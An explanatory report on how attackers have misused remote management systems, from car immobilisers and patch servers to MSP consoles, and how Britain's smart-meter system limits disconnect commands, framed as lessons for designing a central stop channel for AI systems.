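# Remote management systems as the route for mass disabling attacks, and what they imply for AI stop channels

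## How remote management works and how it is taken over

Remote management is the practice of running many devices from one place by sending them commands over a network. An organization with thousands of laptops, phones or modems can install software, change settings, lock a lost machine or erase a stolen one without sending a technician to each device. The accounts, servers and channels used to send those commands make up the management plane. Network engineers use the term to distinguish configuring and monitoring a router from the traffic it forwards. The same distinction applies to any managed device, meaning any computer, phone, modem, vehicle or meter that takes commands from a management plane.

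Whoever controls a fleet's remote management system can disable the fleet about as easily as maintain it. Attackers have done this more than once. In 2022, for example, they wiped satellite modems from inside the network of the operator Viasat. A central stop channel for artificial intelligence, meaning a single route through which some authority could halt many AI systems or AI chips at once, raises the same concern because it would itself be a remote management system.

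Organizations accept the concentration because managing devices one by one scales badly. According to Apple, administrators of its products centrally update software and settings, check that devices comply with policy, install apps, and lock or erase missing equipment. Patching is probably the most pressing of these tasks. On 3 August 2026, the US government added a flaw in one management product to its catalogue of exploited flaws and set 6 August as the deadline for a remedy, according to NIST's vulnerability database. That deadline concerned servers, and most organizations have few of them. Meeting a similar deadline for a program on ten thousand laptops would be hopeless without a central channel.

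Remote management systems go by several names. Endpoint management software, such as the widely used Microsoft Intune, lets an organization control its own computers and phones. For phones, it is usually called mobile device management (MDM), and Jamf Now is one example. Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software lets one IT firm administer the computers of many clients. Large IT departments and managed service providers (MSPs), which are firms that run other organizations' IT, use the RMM product N-central, made by N-able, according to the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Software makers also have an update channel, through which new software, configuration or instructions reach devices already in use.

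### One command, from login to erased phone

Suppose an employee leaves a phone in a taxi and the IT department decides to erase it. An administrator signs in to the admin console, the interface for issuing commands to managed devices or accounts. There the administrator finds the phone and orders a remote wipe, a built-in command that erases a device from a distance.

The console then checks the administrator's role. According to Microsoft's documentation, a role assignment in Intune sets both the actions a person may take and the groups of users and devices they may act on. A Read Only Operator can view devices but not change anything, while a Help Desk Operator can perform remote tasks. Global Administrators and Intune Administrators can read and change everything in Intune. Microsoft notes that the tags that limit other administrators to one region or department have no effect on the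 Intune Administrator role.

If the role permits the wipe, the server puts the order in a queue. Oracle's *iOS Mobile Device Management (MDM) Architecture* describes this step for Oracle's own product. The server then asks Apple's push notification service to wake the phone, and the phone contacts the management server directly over a secured connection to collect the order. According to Apple's *Device management security overview*, the wake-up message contains nothing confidential.

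The management agent is the program on the phone that receives and carries out central commands; on Apple devices it is part of the operating system. According to Jamf, the agent validates the server's certificate, presents the phone's own, and reports either that it is idle or how the previous command went. The server replies with the next command. The agent executes it and answers with an acknowledgement, an error or a "not now", in which case the server tries again later. This repeats until the queue is empty. Omnissa documents much the same queue for its Workspace ONE product, so more than one vendor uses this design. Because commands are queued, a phone that is offline when an order is issued can still collect it when it reconnects.

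Apple's *Commands and queries* defines the erase and lock commands as taking effect immediately. It also lists commands to install an organization's own apps, clear a passcode and create a local administrator account on a device. An intruder at the console can therefore either disable machines or quietly take them over.

### Why an intruder's command works as well as an administrator's

Each check in this sequence verifies where a command came from, not whether anyone with the authority to decide intended it. The login ties a session to an account, the role check ties the account to a set of permissions, and the certificate ties the server to an organization that the phone already trusts. Apple's *Managing Certificates for MDM Servers and Devices* states that devices connect only to servers with valid certificates. This stops an impostor who sets up a rival server, but not an intruder who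 sends commands through the real one. A wipe from a hijacked account comes from the right server, under a permitted role and in the correct format, so the phone has no information that would distinguish it from a wipe the organization wanted.

Engineers deliberately give neither the device nor its user a way to refuse a management command, because someone holding a stolen phone would refuse it. On devices that enrol automatically out of the box, Apple also lets organizations stop the user from removing the management profile. An intruder who takes over the management system can therefore issue commands that users cannot block.

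People or monitoring software have to look outside the command itself for evidence of intent, such as an administrator signing in from an unfamiliar address, or a thousand wipes in an hour from an account that normally orders two a week. Another approach is multi-admin approval, which requires a second administrator to confirm a high-impact command before it runs. Microsoft (2026) recommends it for device wipes, scripts and changes to administrator roles. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeated the advice in an alert about attackers who misuse legitimate endpoint management software. A second approval is better evidence of intent but doesn't prove it, because an intruder who controls two administrator accounts can both issue the command and approve it.

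### Three places where control can be lost

An intruder can take control of an organization's devices through the vendor's own systems, through a vendor's product running on the organization's servers, or through the organization's tenant, its separate area inside a vendor's shared cloud service. These routes differ in how many devices the intruder reaches and who can stop the intrusion.

A vendor's own systems include its update servers, its support consoles (the internal tools support staff use to view or change customers' accounts and devices), and credentials that customers have agreed to trust. In October 2026 attackers used such a credential, belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up clients' email and files from Microsoft 365. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that an administrator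 at each client had granted the application broad permissions, so it could read and write data without anyone signing in, and that one credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application. The security firm Huntress confirmed unauthorized access to at least 162 tenants. The attackers signed in to customer accounts seconds apart in a fixed order, all within about two hours and twenty minutes.

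Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the operation to a group that the company tracks as Storm-0940. ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework that runs on AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with limited human direction. These are unrelated to the management agents on devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), an article on the company's findings, reports 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute against more than 2,250 tenants and describes the group as China-aligned and mainly interested in stealing data. The case is good evidence of how far one vendor credential reaches, but weaker evidence about mass disabling, which the group does not seem to have wanted.

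ConnectWise also told customers that it could not see into their tenants or determine whether intruders had entered any particular one, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). In one tenant, a second ConnectWise application had made itself a global administrator and added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own security product. Those credentials would have stayed valid until 2028, long after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen one. Attempts against 16 tenants in fields such as national security and critical minerals failed, mostly because the targets did not use ConnectWise. The damage was limited to tenants that trusted ConnectWise. Security engineers call this extent the blast radius, meaning the number of devices or customers that one compromised account, server or update can affect.

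N-central shows the risk in a product that customers run themselves, though some of its servers are in the cloud. N-able's *N-central Security Update* (2026) acknowledges that attackers exploited a vulnerability that gave them remote administrative access without authentication. Each N-central server controls the computers of an MSP's clients, so an attacker who takes over one server can reach many businesses. That is fewer than an attacker could reach through the vendor, but every server has the same flaw and each one has to be patched. N-able detected the first attack on 31 July, released a hotfix on 2 August and released another on 6 August after finding a related attack method. The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Huntress checked its partners' reachable servers after patches were available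 and found more than half of the cloud servers and 28.6% of the self-hosted ones unpatched. Microsoft thought it likely, but had not formally confirmed, that a ransomware group was using the flaw. Huntress suggested that operators at higher risk consider switching N-central off, but warned that they would lose central visibility, patching and remote access just when they might need them most.

A customer can lose everything in its tenant while the vendor's service works exactly as designed. In March 2026, intruders used a hijacked Intune administrator account to erase devices at the medical-technology company Stryker without any malware. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who put the number at almost 80,000. The intruders didn't need a wiper, which is malware that destroys data or firmware instead of stealing it, because Intune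 already had an erase command. The blast radius is one customer, although a large customer may own more devices than all the clients of a small MSP.

### Three ways in

Each method of intrusion defeats a different part of the command path. The later checks still work normally, so they approve the intruder's commands as if they were legitimate.

An intruder with a stolen identity logs in as a real user. The intruder may obtain the identity by guessing a password, copying a session or tricking a member of staff into revealing information. Microsoft (2026) traced one campaign in which a group it calls Storm-2949 used social engineering on selected users and went on to take over their organization's cloud systems and endpoints. Applications have identities too, and the ConnectWise credential shows that stealing one can be more useful than stealing an employee's password, because no human is expected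 to be present when an application logs in. As of 19 October 2026, ConnectWise had not explained how the attackers obtained the credential.

A flaw in the server lets an intruder skip the login. The N-central vulnerabilities were authentication bypasses, so the server granted administrator powers to someone who had not proved their identity. Strong passwords and second factors do not help, because the attacker bypasses the login they protect. The management agents on the client machines still correctly authenticate the server and execute what it sends.

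An attacker can also tamper with an update before the vendor signs it, which happens earlier than any login. In code signing, the vendor computes a short fingerprint of the finished file and signs it with a secret key, and the device checks the result against the matching public key. If anyone alters the file after signing, the fingerprint no longer matches and the device rejects the update. But if an intruder inside the vendor's build system alters the file before signing, the vendor signs the altered version and every device accepts it as genuine. This happened to the network-management company SolarWinds in an attack discovered in 2020. The signature shows only that the file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since it was signed. In a staged rollout, the vendor sends a change to a small group first and to the rest only after checks. This limits the harm if the malicious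 code does something noticeable early on, but code that stays inactive for a few weeks may pass the checks.

Stolen identities and server flaws can occur at any of the three places, but tampering occurs mostly at the vendor, because signing happens there.

### The same expected loss in two shapes

A small calculation with invented probabilities shows why central management changes the kind of risk even where the average risk stays the same.

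If an IT department has 10,000 devices, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of being disabled by an attacker, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 devices a year. The standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10. In most years, the department would lose between 80 and 120 devices. A year with 150 losses has a probability of around one in a million, and losing all 10,000 is practically impossible. The department can budget for these losses and keep spares.

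Now suppose that the devices are individually safe but one console controls them all, with a 1% yearly chance that an intruder takes it over and disables everything. The expected loss is again 100 devices a year, but it now comes from a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 10,000. The standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995. A hundred laptops breaking over a year is a nuisance, but losing ten thousand in one morning may stop the whole organization from working, including the people who would do the repairs. Years without an incident are also poor evidence of safety, because at these odds a fleet has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

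Real fleets lie between the two cases. If the failures of any two devices have correlation ρ, the variance in the number of failures among N devices, each with risk p, is N·p·(1−p)·[1 + (N−1)·ρ]. Setting ρ to zero gives the first case, and setting it to one gives the second. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100, so even modest shared exposure adds far more variation than independent failures do.

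The comparison understates the benefit of central management because it holds average losses fixed. If 10,000 devices would each face a 3% yearly risk without central patching, the expected loss is 300 devices a year. If the console cuts that risk to 1% but adds a 1% yearly chance of losing every device, the expected loss falls to about 200. The organization loses fewer devices on average but takes on a risk of total loss that it did not face before. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to lose all the devices together than to lose the same number one at a time, and a hospital may judge this differently from a school.

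Dividing the fleet among ten consoles of 1,000 devices each, with separate accounts and servers, leaves the expected loss through the consoles at 100 devices but lowers the standard deviation to about 315. The chance of some loss rises to nearly 10% a year, but the usual loss is a tenth of the fleet. The improvement depends on the consoles failing independently. Ten consoles that run the same software share its flaws, and if one administrator manages all ten, a thief who steals that administrator's password can reach them all. In either case, the ten behave much more like a single console.

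## Early attacks, 2010–2019: cars, banks, routers and tax software

Between 2010 and 2019, attackers disabled cars, bank computers, home routers and entire company networks through channels that existed to control or maintain them. How hard it was to recover depended mostly on whether the attack destroyed data. Some victims only had to change a password or restart a router, while others had to rebuild thousands of machines.

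### Austin, 2010: a colleague's password

Texas Auto Center sold cars on credit to buyers with poor credit histories. It had fitted about 1,100 cars with a device that could stop the engine from starting, according to Auto Finance News' *Starter Interrupt Nightmare*. The dealership used the device when a buyer fell behind on payments, and could also sound the horn if repossession agents thought the owner was hiding the car. An employee gave the order on a website, and the system, sold by Pay Technologies (PayTeck), relayed it to the car over a pager or cellular network, according to F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010).

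In February 2010, according to police, a 20-year-old dismissed by the dealership signed in and disabled the starters or set off the horns of more than 100 cars. CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?* reports that owners missed work and paid for tow trucks. Cluley's *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars* notes that the dealership had closed the man's account when he left, but he allegedly used a former colleague's. According to ITBusiness.ca, he started with particular customers, then discovered that the account could open the file of every car with the device, and worked down the list.

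The dealership at first took the complaints for mechanical faults. Someone had already been altering customer records since mid-February, and had put one car in the name of the late rapper Tupac Shakur. Then employees noticed an order for $130,000 of parts and equipment from the maker of the devices. The disruption lasted five days, according to Cluley, and ended after PayTeck changed all the passwords and gave the dealership steps for reversing the commands. Nothing on the cars needed rebuilding, because the intruder had used only functions that the system could undo. Police identified their suspect from an internet address in PayTeck's login records.

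Texas Auto Center then reduced the number of employees with access and planned to reset passwords whenever anyone left. PayTeck's chief executive called the incident an "inside invasion", not a hack, and said managing logins was the dealer's job. He also acknowledged that some dealers gave the login to hundreds of employees. Auto Finance News put more of the responsibility on the vendor, arguing that a system that anyone could enter with a colleague's account was not secure enough. The dealership's changes made password theft less likely but did not limit how many cars a single password could disable.

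### South Korea, 2013: wipers delivered as updates

At about 2 pm on 20 March 2013, computers at three South Korean broadcasters (KBS, MBC and YTN) and three banks (Shinhan, NongHyup and Jeju) stopped working and would not restart. The attackers had spread malware through the organizations' own patch-management servers, which normally install software updates on employees' computers. Dark Reading's *How South Korean Bank Malware Spread* reports that AhnLab, the Korean security company that made the servers' software, said intruders used stolen usernames and passwords to distribute the malware in the same way as an ordinary update. The security blog ZATAZ says the attackers also used a management product from the Korean company Hauri.

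The malware included a wiper with a timer. At the set time, it began overwriting the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer needs in order to start. The timer let the attackers distribute the wiper quietly and still make the machines fail together, so a staged rollout would probably not have exposed it.

Accounts differ on how the intruders got into the servers. Computertrends' *South Korean cyberattacks used hijacked patch management accounts* places the weakness in the victims' passwords and quotes AhnLab's early denial that any flaw in its products had played a part. ZATAZ cites later news, from 29 March, that the attackers had used a flaw in AhnLab's product to bypass the login. Both explanations may be true, since the attackers broke into several organizations.

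The counts of damaged machines also differ. Computertrends gives 32,000 PCs, and Dell SecureWorks' *Wiper Malware Analysis Attacking Korean Financial Sector* cites a government figure of more than 30,000 servers and PCs. ZATAZ attributes a count of about 47,800 to the Korean communications regulator. Officials presenting their interim findings on 10 April put the figure at 48,000 computers and servers, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *S. Korea says N. Korea behind computer crash in March*. The last two are evidently the same count, rounded differently. SecureWorks' lower figure already includes servers, so the gap between 30,000 and 48,000 more likely arose because the victims found more damaged machines as they worked through their offices. That makes 48,000 the better figure for the whole attack.

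The figure of 32,000 machines is too high for patch management alone, because AhnLab said that only some of them, an unknown number, had received the malware that way. ZATAZ's analysis of one sample shows that the malware also searched administrators' PCs for saved connections to Unix and Linux servers and used them to wipe those servers. Administrators' PCs were thus a second route to machines that the patch-management servers may not have controlled.

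By 11 am the next day, all the banks had restored operations except for some NongHyup branches, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Response to Cyberattack on Bank Servers* (2013). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports disruption lasting two to five days. ZATAZ's timeline largely reconciles the two accounts. By the morning of 22 March, NongHyup had restored 87% of its cooperatives and 78% of its cash machines, but it did not recover fully until 24 March. The broadcasters stayed on air, although their staff could not log on to news systems for several days.

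South Korean investigators blamed North Korea's military intelligence service. According to Daily NK, they said that at least six computers in North Korea had connected to financial companies 1,590 times since 28 June 2012, and that 30 of the 76 pieces of malware matched code from earlier attacks they attributed to the North. If those dates are right, the intruders had access for almost nine months before they destroyed anything. NongHyup responded by separating its internal network from its external one. This makes it harder for an outsider to reach a patch server, but the server can still install anything on every machine it manages.

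### Deutsche Telekom, 2016: an attack on the routers' own management port

On 27 November 2016, home routers across Germany began to fail. As many as 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost service, about 4.5% of the company's 20 million fixed lines, according to Firstpost's *Failed botnet attack causes internet outage for some Deutsche Telekom customers* (2016). The attack involved remote management, but the attackers do not appear to have entered any of Telekom's management systems.

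Internet providers manage home routers through a standard called TR-069. When a provider has a command for a router, its server sends a short request to a port on the device, usually 7547. The router then contacts the provider's server and collects the command. The request itself should contain no commands, so an outsider should gain nothing by sending the request.

A programming error in one router model broke this arrangement, letting anyone who could reach the port read and change the router's settings and run code on it. Deutsche Telekom's *The open interface myth* traces the attack to a description of this flaw that appeared online in early November, and states that Telekom neither used nor distributed that router model. The attackers wanted to add routers to Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that can flood websites with traffic. They sent their code to port 7547 on huge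 numbers of routers without checking which ones had the flaw.

Telekom's routers did not have the vulnerability. Tests by the security firm Comsecuris showed that they crashed under the attack without becoming infected, according to ESMT's *Mirai goes Deutsche Telekom*. SG Cybersecurity's *900,000 routers hit by huge Mirai worm cyber attack* says malware entered the routers through a vulnerability, but the tests and Telekom's own statement that the infection failed are better evidence. The attackers did not intend the outage, since a crashed router is useless to a botnet.

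These attackers did not have access to Telekom's console, so they could not issue valid orders from it and had to contact each router separately. Many routers failed together because they ran similar software and accepted traffic from anywhere on the internet on the same port, so dividing the fleet among several consoles would have made no difference.

Recovery was also easier because Telekom still controlled its own systems. It filtered the attack traffic in its network, according to its statement in SpeedGuide's *Mirai botnet attacks Deutsche Telekom routers* (2016). It also issued a patch for two router models and told customers to restart their devices. The number of customers without service was falling sharply by Monday. If intruders had taken over the management server, Telekom would have had to remove them before it could trust any update it sent. The SANS Internet Storm Center lists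 earlier flaws in how manufacturers implemented TR-069, including one from 2014 known as Misfortune Cookie.

### NotPetya, 2017: a backdoor in tax software

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use for their taxes. In 2017 attackers put a backdoor, a concealed means of access, in some of its updates. NioGuard (2017) lists three infected versions that the security company ESET had found, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. NioGuard's own copy, a version numbered between the second and the third, was clean, so a customer who inspected one update could not assume that the next was safe.

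The attackers used stolen credentials to reconfigure M.E.Doc's update server so that it passed connections to their own server, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. Customers' computers therefore still contacted the usual address. On 27 June, the attackers used this access to release the malware now known as NotPetya.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, and it asked for $300 in bitcoin per computer. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) concludes that the malware's makers intended to cause damage and had made decryption very unlikely, so in practice it was a wiper. ESET attributes NotPetya to a group it calls TeleBots, and its *TeleBots are back* (2017) presents the outbreak as the latest in a series of similar attacks in Ukraine.

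Cisco Talos reports that Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in that country alone. The malware spread abroad through multinational companies with operations in Ukraine. Once it was on one computer, it copied itself to others using passwords it found in memory and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. The attack could therefore spread from M.E.Doc's customers, who received it through the update channel, to any network connected to theirs, including offices abroad that did not use the program.

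In February 2018, the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. Later that year, Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that a White House assessment had put the total at more than $10 billion, a figure confirmed to him by Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president. Individual companies' estimates cover only their own losses but are more reliable, because they appeared in financial reports. The shipping company Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, and FedEx estimated that the attack's effect on its subsidiary TNT Express cost it $300 million in a single quarter.

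To recover, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018. In Ukraine, the authorities confiscated several of M.E.Doc's update servers, according to Pindrop. This stopped the attackers from using those servers, but it also stopped the vendor from using them to send its customers a repair.

### Managed service providers, 2019: ransomware through the console

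In the first known wave of 2019, attackers exploited a flaw in a plug-in that connected Kaseya's RMM product to ConnectWise's business software. The flaw gave them administrative access to an MSP's management tools, which they used to install the GandCrab ransomware on clients' computers. At one MSP, the ransomware encrypted nearly all the clients' machines, according to Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases.

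WatchGuard's *MSPs Beware*, citing Huntress, reports that at least four MSPs lost all their clients' computers in this way. The attackers demanded $2.44 million from the first MSP, about $1,200 for each of more than 2,000 computers, and the MSP paid part of it. A patch already existed, but Kaseya found that at least 126 MSPs had not installed it.

In June, attackers used a different product, the console that Webroot sold with its antivirus software for managing the protected computers. The console could also run commands on those computers, and the attackers used that function to download ransomware, probably a strain called Sodinokibi, onto clients' machines, according to Dark Reading's *Customers of 3 MSPs Hit in Ransomware Attacks*. Huntress's chief executive did not know how they had got into the console. MSSP Alert (2019) reports that Webroot denied any breach of its product.

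The console already supported two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a one-time code, but Webroot had left it off by default. On 20 June the company logged everyone out and switched it on, according to NetSec.News' *MSP Remote Access Tools Abused to Deploy Ransomware on Client Networks*. This probably reached more organizations than any other change that followed these attacks, because it did not depend on each customer acting.

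On the morning of 16 August 2019, more than 20 public bodies in Texas reported ransomware at the same time. Most were small local governments, according to the state's *Texas DIR issues update on coordinated ransomware attack on multiple government agencies* (2019). The state's Department of Information Resources first counted 23 victims, then revised the number to 22 (The Next Web, 2019). The attackers had compromised a remote monitoring and management (RMM) tool and used it to encrypt data in 22 networks, according to ESET's *Is the prolific GandCrab malware rearing a new head against MSPs?*. The towns shared a managed service provider (MSP) but otherwise had little to do with each other.

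The attackers demanded $2.5 million in total, and a week later there was no sign that anyone had paid. Texas activated its State Operations Center on the morning of the attack and sent help from several agencies. Several cities had resumed normal operations by the following Tuesday, according to the Associated Press' *Ransomware Attack Hits More Than 20 Texas Local Governments* (2019), while others were still restoring their systems. A small town with no security staff of its own would probably have taken longer to recover without the state's help.

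### What defenders believed by the end of 2019

By late 2019, defenders broadly agreed that management tools were themselves a target. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly warned MSPs about such attacks. In November, CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions, listed service providers that ransomware had hit that year and advised organizations to require multifactor login for outsourced services. ESET drew the same lesson from the MSP attacks. Texas also advised organizations to install patches, limit administrative access and keep backups separate from the main network.

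Better login security would probably have stopped the Austin attack and might have stopped the Webroot one, but it would not have helped against the flaw in the Kaseya plug-in or the traffic that crashed Telekom's routers. Prompt patching was good advice for the MSPs that had left the plug-in unrepaired, but the M.E.Doc customers who updated most promptly were the first to install the backdoor. Customers had no good way to tell a malicious update from a genuine one when both came from the vendor's own server.

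Vendors also tended to blame their customers. PayTeck, AhnLab and Webroot each maintained that their product had worked as intended, and PayTeck and AhnLab pointed to passwords that someone else had lost or misused. They may have been right about the passwords, but letting one password disable a whole fleet was also a design choice. The advice from CERT-EU, ESET and Texas concentrated on keeping intruders out of the console, and did not call for approval by more than one administrator or a cap on how many machines one account could change in an hour. In 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Kaseya's own administration server to send ransomware through dozens of MSPs at once.

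## Smart meters and the question of who controls the off switch

The security advice of 2019 focused on keeping intruders out of management systems. Electricity companies had faced a harder version of this problem almost a decade earlier, when they began installing meters that could cut off a home by remote command. The designers of Great Britain's smart meter system tried to limit what an intruder could do after getting in. They required two organizations to handle each disconnect command and capped how many could be sent in a given period.

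### The argument of 2010

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria argued in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) that smart meters gave attackers a new way to black out a country. They wrote that little else works for long without electricity. When power failed in Auckland's business district for six weeks in the 1990s, 60,000 of its 74,000 employees had to work from home or from other offices. In their account, attackers had previously needed to damage power stations, substations or transmission lines, which utilities were defending better each year. Smart meters offered a way round those defences, because an attacker could use them to switch off customers' electricity without damaging the grid.

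Three features together created the danger: a command to disconnect the supply, software that the utility could replace remotely, and cryptographic keys that told the meter which commands and updates to trust. "Who Controls the Off Switch?" describes a worst case in which an attacker takes over the central control system, orders every meter to disconnect, and then changes the meters' keys so that the utility cannot reverse the order. Electricians would have to bypass the meters by hand, one home at a time, and replacing tens of millions of them would take years. The car dealership in Austin could undo its intruder's commands within days because the intruder had not locked it out.

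Anderson and Fuloria considered attacks by hostile governments, terrorists and environmental activists, and by criminals, possibly former employees, who might switch off some meters and demand a ransom to spare the rest. They also considered people who wanted free electricity. The simplest remedy, an emergency "on" switch in every household, was ruled out because customers who had not paid could use it too.

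Utilities wanted the off switch mainly to collect debts. European suppliers generally could not cut off a customer who fell behind, but they could move the customer to a prepayment meter, which might take a court order and a home visit. With a smart meter they could do this remotely. The Italian utility ENEL had installed more than 30 million smart meters and saved a great deal of money. The companion paper, Anderson and Fuloria's *On the security economics of electricity metering*, contrasts the utilities' interest with that of a prudent state, which has reason to fear a switch that works on every home. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a blog post announcing the first paper, questioned whether the government should grant the companies' request.

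"Who Controls the Off Switch?" recommends several protections if meters must have a remote off switch. One is shared control, an idea taken from the command of nuclear weapons. If a supplier lost its key, another company might need to take over its customers' meters, but a single company with that power could also attack them. The paper therefore suggests that two companies, or a company and the regulator, should have to agree before anyone takes over a meter. The regulator's equipment could also limit approvals to a few thousand takeovers a day. A backup key, perhaps kept in a bank vault, would let the industry replace a stolen one.

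Other protections would give people time to react. A meter could warn the household and wait fourteen days before switching to prepayment, so a mass attack through that function would become obvious before anyone lost power. A button on the meter could release a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours. Suppliers could also respond to electricity shortages by raising the price for customers on special tariffs instead of disconnecting them, which would remove one reason for having a fast off command.

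The paper doesn't estimate how likely an attack was, and its worst case assumes that one control system can command every meter with no check on its orders. It's best read as a warning about that design. The British government had already decided to route meter communications through one central body, so the checks on that body mattered a great deal.

### How a disconnect command reaches a British meter

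At the end of June 2026, Great Britain had about 40 million smart gas and electricity meters, according to the UK government's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). About 37.2 million of them were communicating remotely with the customer's supplier. Three quarters of homes had a smart electricity meter, though in about one home in 26 it was working only as a traditional meter, without remote communication.

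The energy department and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, designed the system so that no single compromise would have a significant impact, according to *How concerned should I be about my smart meter security?* (Pourmirza, 2017). They modelled which organizations had to trust each other and what effects deliberate or accidental failures could have. In 2016, the *Financial Times* reported that every meter was going to use the same encryption key until GCHQ intervened. *UK govt warned of smart meter risks in 2012* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) describes that key as a single point of failure.

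Only the supplier registered for a smart meter may order it to cut off a home's electricity, and the order normally has to pass through the Data Communications Company (DCC). DCC's *Consultation on SMETS1 Supporting Requirements* explains that the government licenses DCC to connect smart meters to one secure network, and that the energy regulator, Ofgem, oversees DCC.

The supplier sends DCC a service request that identifies the meter and the action. DCC checks that the supplier is entitled to make the request, translates it into a form the meter can read, and returns the result, called a pre-command. The supplier confirms that the pre-command matches its request, signs it and sends it back. DCC can stop the order at either stage if the volume is too high, according to the Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017). Otherwise it adds its own authentication code and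 transmits the command to a communications hub in the house, which passes it to the meter. The meter checks the supplier's signature and DCC's code, and disconnects the supply only if both are valid.

The supplier therefore cannot reach the meter without DCC, and DCC cannot create a valid disconnect command without the supplier's signature. This goes further than multi-admin approval in office software, where both administrators usually work for the same organization. DCC can confirm that the right supplier sent the order, but it does not know whether the house is empty, so it passes on a single malicious order as readily as a proper one. It has a reason to intervene only when the number of orders is unusual.

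### Counting the commands

Each kind of request has its own volume limit. A supplier states how many requests of each kind it expects to send within a period of between one minute and 30 days. Under the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, a supplier that states no figure for a critical command gets a limit of zero per day. DCC's *SEC Appendix AM*, which covers first-generation meters, defines a critical instruction as one that could affect the energy supply or the security of a device in the home, unless it is expected to add to the customer's credit. A supplier must therefore declare in advance how many homes it may need to disconnect.

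DCC also sets its own limits. According to the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, it counts each type of message across all suppliers and checks whether values inside messages are too high or too low. The second check could help against an attack Anderson and Fuloria foresaw, in which the attacker raises a prepayment customer's tariff so far that the credit runs out, without sending a disconnect command.

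DCC quarantines messages that exceed a limit, holding them in its central systems before they reach a meter, and alerts the supplier. If the supplier's limit caused the hold, the supplier investigates and marks each message for release or deletion. If DCC's limit caused it, DCC investigates and can insist that the supplier delete the messages. DCC archives any remaining messages after 120 hours and deletes the archive 30 days later.

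Suppliers can raise their own limits. One of a supplier's authorized officers signs a file with the new figures, and DCC has up to 72 hours to process it, or 24 hours if the supplier justifies an urgent change. DCC compares the figures with its guidance. If they look wrong, it phones a senior officer at the supplier for confirmation, using contact details it already holds. The call makes it harder for an intruder who controls the supplier's computers but not its senior staff to raise the limits. But if the officer confirms the figures, DCC has to apply them.

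### What an attacker inside one supplier could still do

An intruder who can use a supplier's signing system can disconnect that supplier's customers up to the volume limit, because the commands look like the supplier's ordinary ones. The intruder can also choose which homes to disconnect, so even a few disconnections could do serious harm if they affect people who depend on medical equipment.

To go further, the intruder needs the key with which an authorized officer signs files, and could then ask for a higher limit or release quarantined commands. An attacker who holds both keys has defeated most of the protection that the supplier's own limit provides. When a supplier releases messages held under that limit, DCC checks the file's signature and format, but the rules do not require it to check whether the release makes sense. The periods of 24 and 72 hours are deadlines for DCC to act,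 not minimum waiting times, so they don't guarantee the pause that a fourteen-day delay would have given.

DCC's limit is then the main obstacle, because the supplier cannot change it. Some invented figures show how much the level of that limit matters. Suppose that a supplier has 4 million customers and a limit of 400 disconnections a day, and that DCC allows 5,000 a day across all suppliers, of which normal business uses 1,000. An intruder who controls only the signing system can cut off at most 400 homes a day. An intruder who can also raise the supplier's limit can cut off about 4,000 a day, and would need 1,000 days to reach every customer. If DCC allowed 500,000 a day, the same attack would take little more than a week. Without any limits, the intruder could send all 4 million commands as fast as the network could carry them.

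A slow attack is also easier to stop, because households without power would ring their supplier within hours, much as stranded drivers did in Austin. A gradual loss of customers does less damage to the grid than a sudden one, which can upset the balance between supply and demand.

To disconnect more homes than DCC's limit allows, the attacker would also have to breach DCC or get help from someone who works there. Even then, the supplier's signature would work only on its own customers' meters. An attacker who breached only DCC could not sign disconnect commands but could block legitimate commands, including those to reconnect homes. Reconnect commands also affect the energy supply, so they probably count as critical and have a volume limit too. A limit meant to slow an attack could therefore also slow the recovery. Any central channel for stopping AI systems would have the same problem if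 restarting them went through the same controls.

The separation does not cover every meter. Some suppliers may communicate directly with meters, for example at business premises, according to *CPA Security Characteristic Smart Metering Communications Hub* (2026), a specification from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The supplier then takes on DCC's role, so an intruder does not need to get past a second organization. Suppliers also ran first-generation meters themselves before DCC took them over.

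### Criticism of the design

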